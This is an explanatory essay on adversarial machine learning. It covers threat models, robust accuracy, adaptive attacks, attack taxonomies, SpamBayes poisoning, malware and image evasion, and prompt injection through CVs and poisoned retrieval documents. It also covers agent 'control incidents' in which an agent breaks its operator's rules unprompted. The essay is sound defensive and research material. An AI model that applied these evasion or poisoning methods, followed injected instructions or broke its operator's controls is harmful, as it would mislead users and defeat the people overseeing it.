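# Attacks on machine learning: how vulnerability and immunity are assessed, and which defences have held

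## What it means for a model to be vulnerable or immune

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker may alter the inputs a system receives, corrupt the data it learns from, plant false material in the documents it looks up, or query it repeatedly to extract private information. Early work dealt largely with spam filters, but the field now includes language models that read email, browse the web and operate other software. Defences have a poor record. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly show most newly proposed defences to be incorrect. Understanding why this keeps happening requires knowing roughly how a model learns and exactly what a claim of security means.

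### Models, training and gradients

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input in numerical form, such as an email or a photograph, and returns an output, such as "spam" or a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. A very simple spam filter might have one weight for each word, add up the weights of the words in a message, and block the message if the total is above zero. A large language model is the same kind of function, with billions of parameters and far more complicated arithmetic.

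Training sets a model's parameters. In the most common form, a developer collects examples with their right answers and chooses a loss function, a formula that turns the model's error on an example into a number that is near zero for a good answer and large for a bad one. The gradient shows, for each parameter, whether the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly, and how steeply. As Google's *Linear regression* lesson describes, training repeatedly computes the loss, finds the direction that lowers it, and adjusts the parameters, until further rounds no longer help much. *Gradient Descent*, a popular explainer, compares this to walking downhill in a landscape where position represents the parameters and height represents the loss. After training, the developer tests the model on examples it has not seen.

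Training uses this calculation to adjust the parameters so that the error on the examples shrinks. An attacker with a copy of the model can use it to change the input so that the error grows, leaving the parameters fixed. Suppose the simple filter gives "prize" a weight of 2, "claim" 1, "invoice" −1.5 and "minutes" −2. A message containing the first two words scores 3, and the filter blocks it. Adding the other two lowers the score to −0.5, so the message gets through, still offering the prize. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in this way, usually slightly, to cause a wrong output. This kind of attack is called evasion.

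### Why learned systems fail differently from programmed ones

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK* that the standard result in learning theory bounds a model's expected error, which is an average over data from the same source as its training data. The result doesn't guarantee that the model is right on any particular input. In the extreme case, a model could score 100% on its test and be wrong on every input that has no chance of occurring naturally. Those errors are harmless until somebody chooses inputs deliberately. According to *SoK*, most attacks work by creating a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is later given.

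Developers can usually fix a vulnerability in ordinary software with a small change to the code. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, point out that a learned model is shaped by data, so there is rarely a faulty line to correct. Developers can retrain the model, but this can make it less accurate. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to harden image classifiers, whose accuracy fell from 79% to 62% after extra training on more than a billion images, and which attackers could still fool more than half the time. Those figures are old, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) also notes that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix.

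Language models are also vulnerable because they don't separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text, so an attacker can hide instructions in text the model will read. This attack is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application inside a CV. SQL injection was once a serious problem for databases, which would run commands that attackers typed into form fields. Programmers can now prevent it by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

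Models are still exposed to traditional attacks, and a thief who breaks into a server can steal one without knowing any machine learning. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* treats the new attacks as adding to the traditional ones.

### The threat model

The claim that a filter is secure can't be tested without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. It is convenient to split capabilities into access and budget, since two attackers with the same access may have very different resources.

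Take a spammer facing a commercial email filter.

| Part | The spammer's case |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get an advertisement into the inbox. Making the filter block somebody's honest mail is no use to this attacker. |
| Knowledge | How the filter works in general, but not its weights. |
| Access | Can write any message, and can send trial messages to an account of the spammer's own to see where they land. |
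| Budget | 1,000 trial messages, and at most 20 added words, with the advertisement still readable at the end. |

A developer can now make a falsifiable claim, for instance that the filter stops 90% of this spammer's messages. Changing any row of the table changes the question being tested. The spammer in the table can only send queries, so the attack is black-box. If the spammer had the model's weights, the attack would be white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model's internals. If the spammer could also mark messages as "not spam" and the filter learned from those reports, the spammer could attack the filter through its training data.

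For images, researchers usually express the budget as a distance. Carlini and colleagues give a common measure of worst-case loss, which runs in essence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct answer, *f* the model, *L* the loss, *D* the distance between the original and the altered input *x′*, and *ε* the budget for that distance. With one popular choice of *D*, the attacker may change every pixel by up to *ε*. The formula takes the most damaging permitted alteration of each input and then averages over inputs. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a good estimate of the average. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible, because it ranges over every alteration the budget allows. An attack searches for that maximum but may stop before finding it.

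A distance budget is also somewhat artificial, since a malware author doesn't care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats imperfectly, but defend them by arguing that a model which fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

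Suppose a tester runs 1,000 inputs through a model, which gets 950 right. The tester then attacks every input within the stated budget, and the model gets 700 right. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs the model gets right, is 95%. Robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the attack, is 70%. The attack turned 250 of the 950 correct answers into wrong ones, so its success rate is about 26%. This is lower than the 30% error rate under attack, which also counts the 50 inputs the model got wrong before the attack.

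Some publications define an attack's success rate as the share of targets on which the attacker eventually succeeds, and others as the share of individual attempts that succeed. If an attacker fails nine times against a single target and then succeeds, the success rate is 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

Measured robustness also depends on how a tester combines several attacks. Suppose one attack fools the model on 200 of the 950 inputs and another on 150, with 100 inputs in common. Measured separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 75% and 80%. But an attacker who tries both succeeds on 250 inputs, which lowers robust accuracy to 70%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the worst result for each input before averaging.

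Even then, 70% is only an upper limit, because a better attack might lower the figure but can't raise it. Any report should also give clean accuracy, since a filter that blocks every message lets no spam through but is useless.

### Three things people mean by immunity

Often "immune" means only that nobody has broken the system yet. The proper word for that is "resistant", and the evidence for it is a record of who attacked the system, what they knew, how long they spent, and how hard they tried to defeat this particular defence. A long record of failed attacks by capable people who wanted to succeed is strong evidence, more so than a short record of attempts by the defence's own inventors.

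A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change a given output. The evidence for it is the mathematics, plus a check that the running system matches what the proof describes. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks can't. If a proof covers 400 of the 1,000 inputs in the example above, true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 70%. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover a specific set of examples and guarantee nothing about the next input to arrive, which is the one the user cares about. General proofs are also scarce. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, write that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the information-theoretic kind found in cryptography.

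In containment, the designer assumes that an attacker will fool the model and arranges the rest of the system to prevent the resulting harm. A mail program that never runs attachments is safe from a malicious attachment even if the spam filter misses it. For language models, David C recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards on what the system can do, and passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A model reading strangers' email would then have only the tools that the designer would give a stranger. To check containment, an evaluator lists every action open to the system, supposes that the attacker dictates the model's output, and confirms that none of those actions causes the harm in question. Containment covers only the harms checked for, so an assistant that can't forward anyone's files may still give its user a false summary.

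Strictly, a model is immune only if no attack within a stated threat model can succeed. A certificate can establish this for particular outputs and containment for particular harms, but a record of resisting attacks cannot, however long it is.

### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and Kerckhoffs's principle

A static attack is a fixed attack, or list of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that defence. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can make a defence look stronger than it is, because it may block everything on the list and little else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language-model defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original evaluations of most of the twelve had reported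 attack success rates near zero.

Adapting an attack to a defence needn't take much ingenuity. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a layered defence for a language model that retrieves stored documents, and reports that an attacker who had only read the defence's specification could defeat it.

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works. In 1883, Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs was thinking of codebooks, tables and machines. So many people carry these into battle that the enemy is bound to get hold of some. The key is different because the correspondents can change it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system".

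*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) observes that the designs of many detectors are public, and that attackers can infer or steal the rest. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret, but it must be easy to replace, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed set added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

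*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests its own defence against an attacker who adapts to it, which is unusual. The attacker spies on a model through the power consumption of a shared chip, and the defence distorts the signal by a fixed, public rule. At its strongest setting, the defence limited one attacking model to 45.5% accuracy. After the attacker retrained on signals distorted by the same rule, accuracy rose to 56.5%. The paper claims no security against an adaptive attacker and calls this kind of defence obfuscation.

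A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold. Hiding a model's details can slow attackers down, but it shouldn't count towards a claim of immunity. The usual objection to assuming full knowledge is that real attackers rarely have it. This has some force, since Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical, and a successful white-box attack in a laboratory doesn't show that a real attacker could repeat it.

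The same goes for assuming a lazy attacker. Carlini writes in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that no reasonable threat model lets an attacker compute 10 or 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues similarly don't count a defence as effective if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours. Kerckhoffs replied to people who thought a cipher need only hold for three or four hours that once the enemy has read one message, they can read every other message in the same key. An attack on a widely used model can likewise be reused often enough to justify the effort of finding it.

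### Why one success outweighs many failures

A model is immune if no attack within the threat model works, so a single working attack refutes a claim of immunity. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry, because the attacker needs only one working attack while the defender has to show that none exists. But if a developer claims robustness only to changes below a certain size, fooling the model with a larger change doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the claim was of little use. Similarly, to refute a claim about a rate, such as 70% robust accuracy, an attack must push the rate below the claimed figure.

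A failed attack shows much less than a successful one, partly because failures can be rare and still exploitable. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker can search for the failure instead of sampling at random.

The other reason is that an attack can fail because of its own faults. The tester may have run too few steps, or the defence may have obscured the gradient that guides the search, so that the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined owed their apparent strength to obscured gradients. Some simple checks expose a broken attack. For example, an attacker who may change an image by any amount can replace it altogether, and should succeed every time.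 If the success rate levels off at 60%, the attack is faulty and its failures are not evidence that the defence works.

Even adaptive attacks can be carried out half-heartedly, particularly by the inventor of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes breaking thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. The problem extends well beyond misclassified images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) looks at attacks that reconstruct a model's training images, and argues that some defences had looked more private than they were because they were tested with fixed attacks and a single arbitrary measure.

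Failed attacks are still worth reporting if readers can tell how serious the attempt was. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) is a decent example. In its tests of language-model defences, every figure comes from an attacker who knows the defence, and the paper states when a lack of resources ruled out building an adaptive attack on one of them.

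## 2004 to 2026: How attacks came to be sorted into classes

A defence can stop one kind of attack completely and do almost nothing against another, so any claim about a defence has to name the kind of attack. Most of the terms for these kinds come from work on spam filters in the 2000s. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004. It describes as a misconception the view, found in many papers, that the field began in 2014, when researchers fooled image classifiers with changes too small to see.

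### Spam filtering as a game

When *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) appeared, some learning systems could already cope with data that drifted over the years, but they assumed that the drift had nothing to do with the system itself. Spammers change their messages because of the filter, so the paper treated filtering as a game between spammer and filter, each with costs and gains.

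In this game every change to a message costs the spammer something, since a cluttered advertisement sells less. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through:

$$\min_{x'} W(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x') \le t$$

Here *x* is the original message, *x′* the altered one, *W* the cost of the changes, *S* the filter's score and *t* the score above which it blocks a message. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the simple word-weight filter, an advertisement scoring 3 needed both "invoice" (−1.5) and "minutes" (−2) to fall below zero. If each added word costs 1 unit, the spammer will add both when a delivered message is worth 5, but not when it is worth 1.

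The improved filter responds by checking whether a spammer could profitably have turned some spam message into the innocent-looking one it has received, and adjusts its estimate accordingly. In tests on spam, this filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that the method relies on the spammer tuning messages optimally against the old filter. If the spammer changes nothing, the improved filter gets some messages wrong that the old one got right.

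Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each player knows everything about the other, which they admitted was unlikely in practice. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how much an attacker could learn by sending queries. They showed that if a filter adds up weights, an attacker who starts with one blocked message and one accepted message can find the accepted message closest to the one they want to send. The number of queries this takes stays manageable as the vocabulary grows.

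### Three axes

These papers dealt with particular attackers. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) tried to cover all attackers by describing an attack along three axes.

The influence axis separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and probe the finished model or alter its inputs. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, where any error of a given kind is enough. The last axis is the security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, and an availability attack makes the system unusable. In 2006 the group counted both missed threats and false alarms towards an availability attack, but by 2010 it had narrowed the term to denial of service, usually caused by blocking harmless inputs.

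Two choices on each of three axes give eight classes. The 2010 paper illustrates them with email:

| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: honest mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless messages containing the same words as a planned spam, so that the filter learns to trust them. | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to distrust them. |
| **Exploratory** | Disguise the spam with misspellings or synonyms. | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |

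Each cell has a targeted and an indiscriminate version. For instance, a spammer may need to get one particular message through, or may accept any of several.

The forged-address example is a little awkward because the filter makes no mistake in it. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system were uncommon, and suggest that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to cause a denial of service. They did foresee that an attacker could swamp a filter with images that take a long time to analyse. Such attacks are now called energy-latency attacks and have an entry in NIST's index.

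### The attack on SpamBayes

SpamBayes was a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it through its training data in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives, and that it correctly labels every attack email as spam. They also assumed that the attacker can write any text in the body of an email but has little control over the headers.

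SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score between 0 (honest) and 1 (spam):

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here *s<sub>w</sub>* is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and *h<sub>w</sub>* is the same share for honest emails. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most extreme ones into a score for the whole message. It marks the message as spam if that score is above 0.9, as honest if it is 0.15 or lower, and as "unsure" if it is in between.

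Suppose the training set has 5,000 honest emails and 5,000 spam, and a word appears in 20 of the honest emails and one of the spam. Its spam score is about 0.05. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.83. For a more common word, found in 500 honest emails and 50 spam, the same attack raises the score only from 0.09 to 0.23. So a small number of attack emails can turn many uncommon words from signs of honest email into signs of spam, including the names and technical terms that distinguish a person's real correspondence.

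Nelson and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the dictionary attack, each attack email contained a huge list of words. With a list of 90,000 words taken from internet discussion groups, attack emails making up 1% of the training set caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues concede that the 1% is a bit misleading because the emails are so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

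The focused attack aims to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words the email will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, although the test had only 20 targets.

The dictionary attack and the focused attack are both causative availability attacks, but the first is indiscriminate and the second is targeted. The label describes the damage to the filter, which may differ from the attacker's goal. A user who keeps losing real mail will probably turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

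The difference between targeted and indiscriminate attacks mattered a lot for defence. Nelson and colleagues proposed a check called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each new email, the defender trains small filters with and without it, tests them on messages whose labels are known, and discards the email if it makes the results much worse. In the 2010 tests, RONI caught every dictionary email. In focused attacks, it caught only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. In that last case, 21% of the targeted emails reached the inbox, compared with none before RONI was applied.

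This makes sense because a dictionary email makes the filter less accurate on almost all mail, including the test messages, while a focused email affects one future message. RONI also made training about a hundred times slower and cut the share of honest mail correctly classified from 97% to 95%. Both papers tested it only with static attacks designed against the unprotected filter.

### Privacy, knowledge and constraints

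Barreno and colleagues mentioned in 2010 that a filter might leak personal information about the mail it learned from, but left the problem to later research. Biggio and Roli's version of the taxonomy includes privacy violation alongside integrity and availability.

Their version also separates two meanings of "targeted". Barreno's meaning is that the attacker cares which inputs the model gets wrong. The other is that the attacker cares what the wrong answer is, for example wanting a stop sign read as a speed limit rather than as just any other sign. Biggio and Roli call this error specificity. Some papers on image classifiers use "targeted" in this second sense, so a "targeted attack success rate" can mean two different things.

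Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows only some of these can often collect similar data, train a substitute model and develop the attack on that. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with zero knowledge. For example, if a malware author adds code that never runs, it has no effect on a detector that works by watching programs run, so the malware author has to know at least roughly what the detector examines.

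Finally, they add constraints on what the attacker may change. Altered malware, for example, must still work as malware, so a measured success rate is too high if it counts attacks that break their own payload.

### The NIST editions

NIST first attempted a common vocabulary in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft organised around attacks, defences and consequences. Four of its five authors worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. NIST never finalised this draft, and in March 2023 replaced it with one by another team, Vassilev and colleagues. NIST published the final version of the new draft in January 2024, though it is labelled as the 2023 edition. This version also covers large language models and chatbots.

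For the March 2025 edition, NIST restructured the material on generative AI and added an index of attacks and mitigations. Each attack has a number in the index, so that a contract or test report can refer to it exactly. Vassilev, the lead author, has suggested that companies could build compliance-checking products on the index.

The 2025 edition classifies attacks along five axes:

- **System type.** Predictive systems return a label or a number, as a spam filter does. Generative systems produce text, images or other content.
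- **Life-cycle stage.** The attack takes place during training or after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants to violate availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems there is also misuse, which means getting round the developer's protections against harmful uses.
- **Capabilities.** These include control over training data, model parameters, source code or the inputs to a finished model, and the ability to send queries. A limit on labels also belongs here. The SpamBayes attacker worked under one, since the emails always went into training as spam.
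- **Knowledge.** This runs from white-box to black-box, with grey-box attackers, who know some of the details, in between.

The knowledge axis records what an attacker knows, not how the attacker uses it. Vassilev and colleagues place adaptive attacks in the white-box category, but a tester who knows every detail of a defence can still run a standard attack without adapting it to that defence. A test reported as "white-box" may therefore not have included any attempt to defeat the defence.

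The distinction between predictive and generative systems is useful mainly because of misuse. Unlike a spam filter, whose output is harmless in itself, a generative model may be able to give dangerous instructions. Its user can therefore be the attacker, and the victim can be someone who has never used the system.

The table below lists the main classes of attack on both predictive and generative systems. Each entry in the last column assumes a stated limit on what the attacker can do.

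| Class | Stage | Access needed | Property violated | What immunity would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of an input, plus queries or a copy of the model | Integrity | No permitted change to an input turns a right answer into a wrong one. |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Availability | No permitted corruption of the data lowers overall accuracy by more than a stated amount. |
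| Targeted poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Integrity | No permitted corruption changes the answer on the inputs the attacker has chosen. |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Usually some training data and later inputs; sometimes the source code or the model | Mainly integrity | No trigger that the attacker could plant changes the model's behaviour. |
| Model poisoning | Training | Control of parameters, or of updates sent to a shared model | Integrity or availability | No permitted tampering with the parameters or updates causes chosen errors or general failure. |
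| Membership inference | Deployment | Queries | Privacy | Answers don't help anyone tell whether a given record was in the training data. |
| Reconstruction | Deployment | Queries | Privacy | Nobody can recover the contents of a training record from the model. |
| Property inference | Deployment | Queries | Privacy | Answers reveal no protected fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a disease. |
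| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries | Privacy | Nobody can build a copy of a stated quality within the query budget. |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | The user's own prompts | Misuse | No prompt gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. |
| Prompt injection | Deployment | Content that the model will read | Integrity, availability or privacy | No third party's text makes the system follow instructions against its intended ones. |
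| Supply-chain attack | Before deployment | Control of a dataset, software component or ready-made model from a supplier | Any | No tampering by a supplier changes what the finished system does. |

Immunity to some classes of attack is a much more ambitious goal than immunity to others. If queries are unlimited, no model with a finite number of inputs can be immune to model extraction, because an attacker could record the model's answer to every input. For property inference, the developer has to say which patterns in the data are secret before anyone can test whether they leak, because a model is useful only if it reflects some general patterns.

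According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and later inputs. A defender could therefore stop a typical backdoor attack by keeping the poisoned examples out of training or by keeping the trigger out of the finished model's inputs.

NIST's categories aren't perfectly tidy. NIST lists model extraction under privacy, although people in traditional computer security would more naturally speak of confidentiality. The index has no separate entry for jailbreaks. The closest is prompt injection, which is listed as a misuse violation, and NIST uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in third-party content. Supply-chain attacks have a top-level heading alongside availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, even though those four are kinds of damage and a supply chain is a way into a system. So a backdoored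 model downloaded from a supplier fits under two headings.

### The 2026 draft and attacks on agents

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition, numbered SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft still arranges attacks by learning method, life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it adds an index of attacks on agents alongside the general one. It also replaces the 2025 edition's "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, without implying that the systems are cleverer than people.

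*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act by itself in pursuit of a specified goal. An agent usually combines at least one generative model with software that gives the model tools. A successful attack can therefore make an agent delete a file or send a payment, whereas the same attack on a chatbot would produce bad text.

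The same document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls, when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. An agent that leaks a file because of instructions on a web page has been attacked, and the case belongs in a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. If nobody prompted the leak, it is a control incident, and a defence against prompt injection may do nothing about it. Investigators may have trouble telling the two apart until they know everything the agent read.

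### Catalogues for practitioners

Security teams also use catalogues with looser definitions. MITRE ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. ATLAS groups techniques by the intruder's aim at each stage, such as scouting the target, gaining access or stealing data, and includes case studies. This arrangement suits a team reconstructing an incident, since an intruder may steal a password, query a model and poison a dataset in a single operation.

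OWASP, a software security non-profit, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 top-ten list of risks for applications that use language models. The list mixes attacks with design mistakes, such as "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its job requires. This mixture probably helps a developer decide what to fix first, though it would be a fault in a taxonomy of attacks. The list doesn't provide a way to measure security, so a company can address all ten entries without showing that its system withstands any of the listed attacks.

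### A hard case: the poisoned document

Suppose a company's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it answers questions by searching a store of documents and adding the best matches to the language model's prompt. An attacker who can edit one of the sources adds a page giving false bank details for a supplier. Weeks later an employee asks where to send the supplier's payment, and the assistant gives the attacker's account number.

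This closely resembles poisoning, because the attacker corrupts stored data in advance and the corruption affects everyone who asks the question. But Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as control over part of the training data, and here no training takes place. Retraining the model therefore wouldn't help, but deleting the page would fix the problem.

One could also call the attack evasion, because the page reaches a trained model as part of its input. In a typical evasion attack, though, the attacker submits the altered input, and here an innocent employee asks the question. If the page contained hidden instructions, the attack would clearly be prompt injection. But the page contains only a false statement, so a model that ignored every instruction in its documents would still repeat the wrong account number. If the page had come in a collection bought from a data vendor, this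 would also be a supply-chain attack.

Barreno's influence axis fits this case poorly because it was drawn up when a filter such as SpamBayes got its information about email only from training, so an attacker had to tamper with training to corrupt it. Retrieval gives a system a second source of information, which anyone with editing rights can change at any time. Barreno's scheme would class such a change as exploratory because it leaves training untouched, although its effects persist as those of a causative attack do.

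No single class name fits the attack, but the separate axes still describe it well. It happens after deployment, violates integrity and targets one kind of question. The attacker needs permission to edit one source and a rough idea of what employees ask, but no queries and no knowledge of the model. A tester could turn this description into an experiment by planting a fixed number of false pages, asking a set of payment questions and counting the wrong answers. A tester who started from the label "prompt injection" might plant only instructions, and so pass a system that gives wrong answers when it reads false pages containing no instructions.

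Immunity here means that no page the attacker can add changes the answer to any payment question. An assistant that takes payment details from pages the attacker can edit, and is supposed to notice genuine changes of account, won't be immune unless it has another way to tell true pages from false ones. The designer could instead have the assistant copy payment details only from a database that the attacker can't write to.

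## 2013 to 2018: Altered inputs, and the first defences that failed

The evasion methods of the 2000s worked on fairly simple models, such as spam filters that add up word weights. In 2013 two groups extended evasion to neural networks, which pass an input through several layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. Over the next five years researchers proposed dozens of defences. Most of those that others tested properly had stopped the attacks then in use without making the model much safer.

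### Malicious PDFs and misread photographs

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, the online version of a 2013 conference paper) describes an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counted how often about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. It followed the gradient to lower the detector's score, and whenever a step exceeded the limit on added keywords, it moved back to the limit. Against a detector that added up weighted counts, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to evade it.

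The same attack worked on non-linear detectors. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes this as the first evidence that such detectors were vulnerable. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because, as Biggio and colleagues noticed, a network's score was almost flat for many malicious files. The gradient therefore gave the attack no direction, and it stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless files, the attack worked on the networks too. Many later defences also resisted only one way of searching for inputs that fool the model.

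Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did something similar to image classifiers, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* answer *l*:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the *m* pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard optimiser to find an approximate answer. This worked on every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one demonstration, a leading classifier labelled every photograph in an altered set "ostrich".

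Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. A classifier still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets in a very irregular function. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

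Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "yes" if the weighted sum is above zero. For some input, the sum is 0.5. An attacker can flip the answer by lowering every feature with a positive weight by 0.06 and raising every feature with a negative weight by 0.06. Each change lowers the sum by only 0.0006, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.6, to −0.1. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.02.

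In general, if an attacker shifts *n* features by *ε* each and the average weight has size *m*, the score moves by *εmn*. With 100 features instead of 1,000, the same shift would move the score by only 0.06. Images have thousands of pixels, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption and found it false. An image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and moving in the attack's direction crosses more of these regions than moving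 in a random direction.

In support of the linear account, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from images to their adversarial versions and found that the score for the wrong class rose almost steadily, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible, since a line with many small bends can still rise at a roughly constant rate. The linear account therefore seems to describe well how an attack raises the wrong class's score, though it isn't literally true of the network around an image.

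### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers mostly measure the change *δ* to an image in one of two ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The L0 measure counts the changed pixels.

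MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an image by 0.06 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.06 and an L2 norm of 1.68. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both measures. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore permits only the first change and an L2 limit of 1.2 permits only the second, so a defence that holds under one norm may fail under the other.

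Some limits on how much an attacker may change a picture are too loose to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into the same plain grey. An earlier paper had tested only one weak attack and reported 70% accuracy against changes of 0.7, which no classifier could really achieve.

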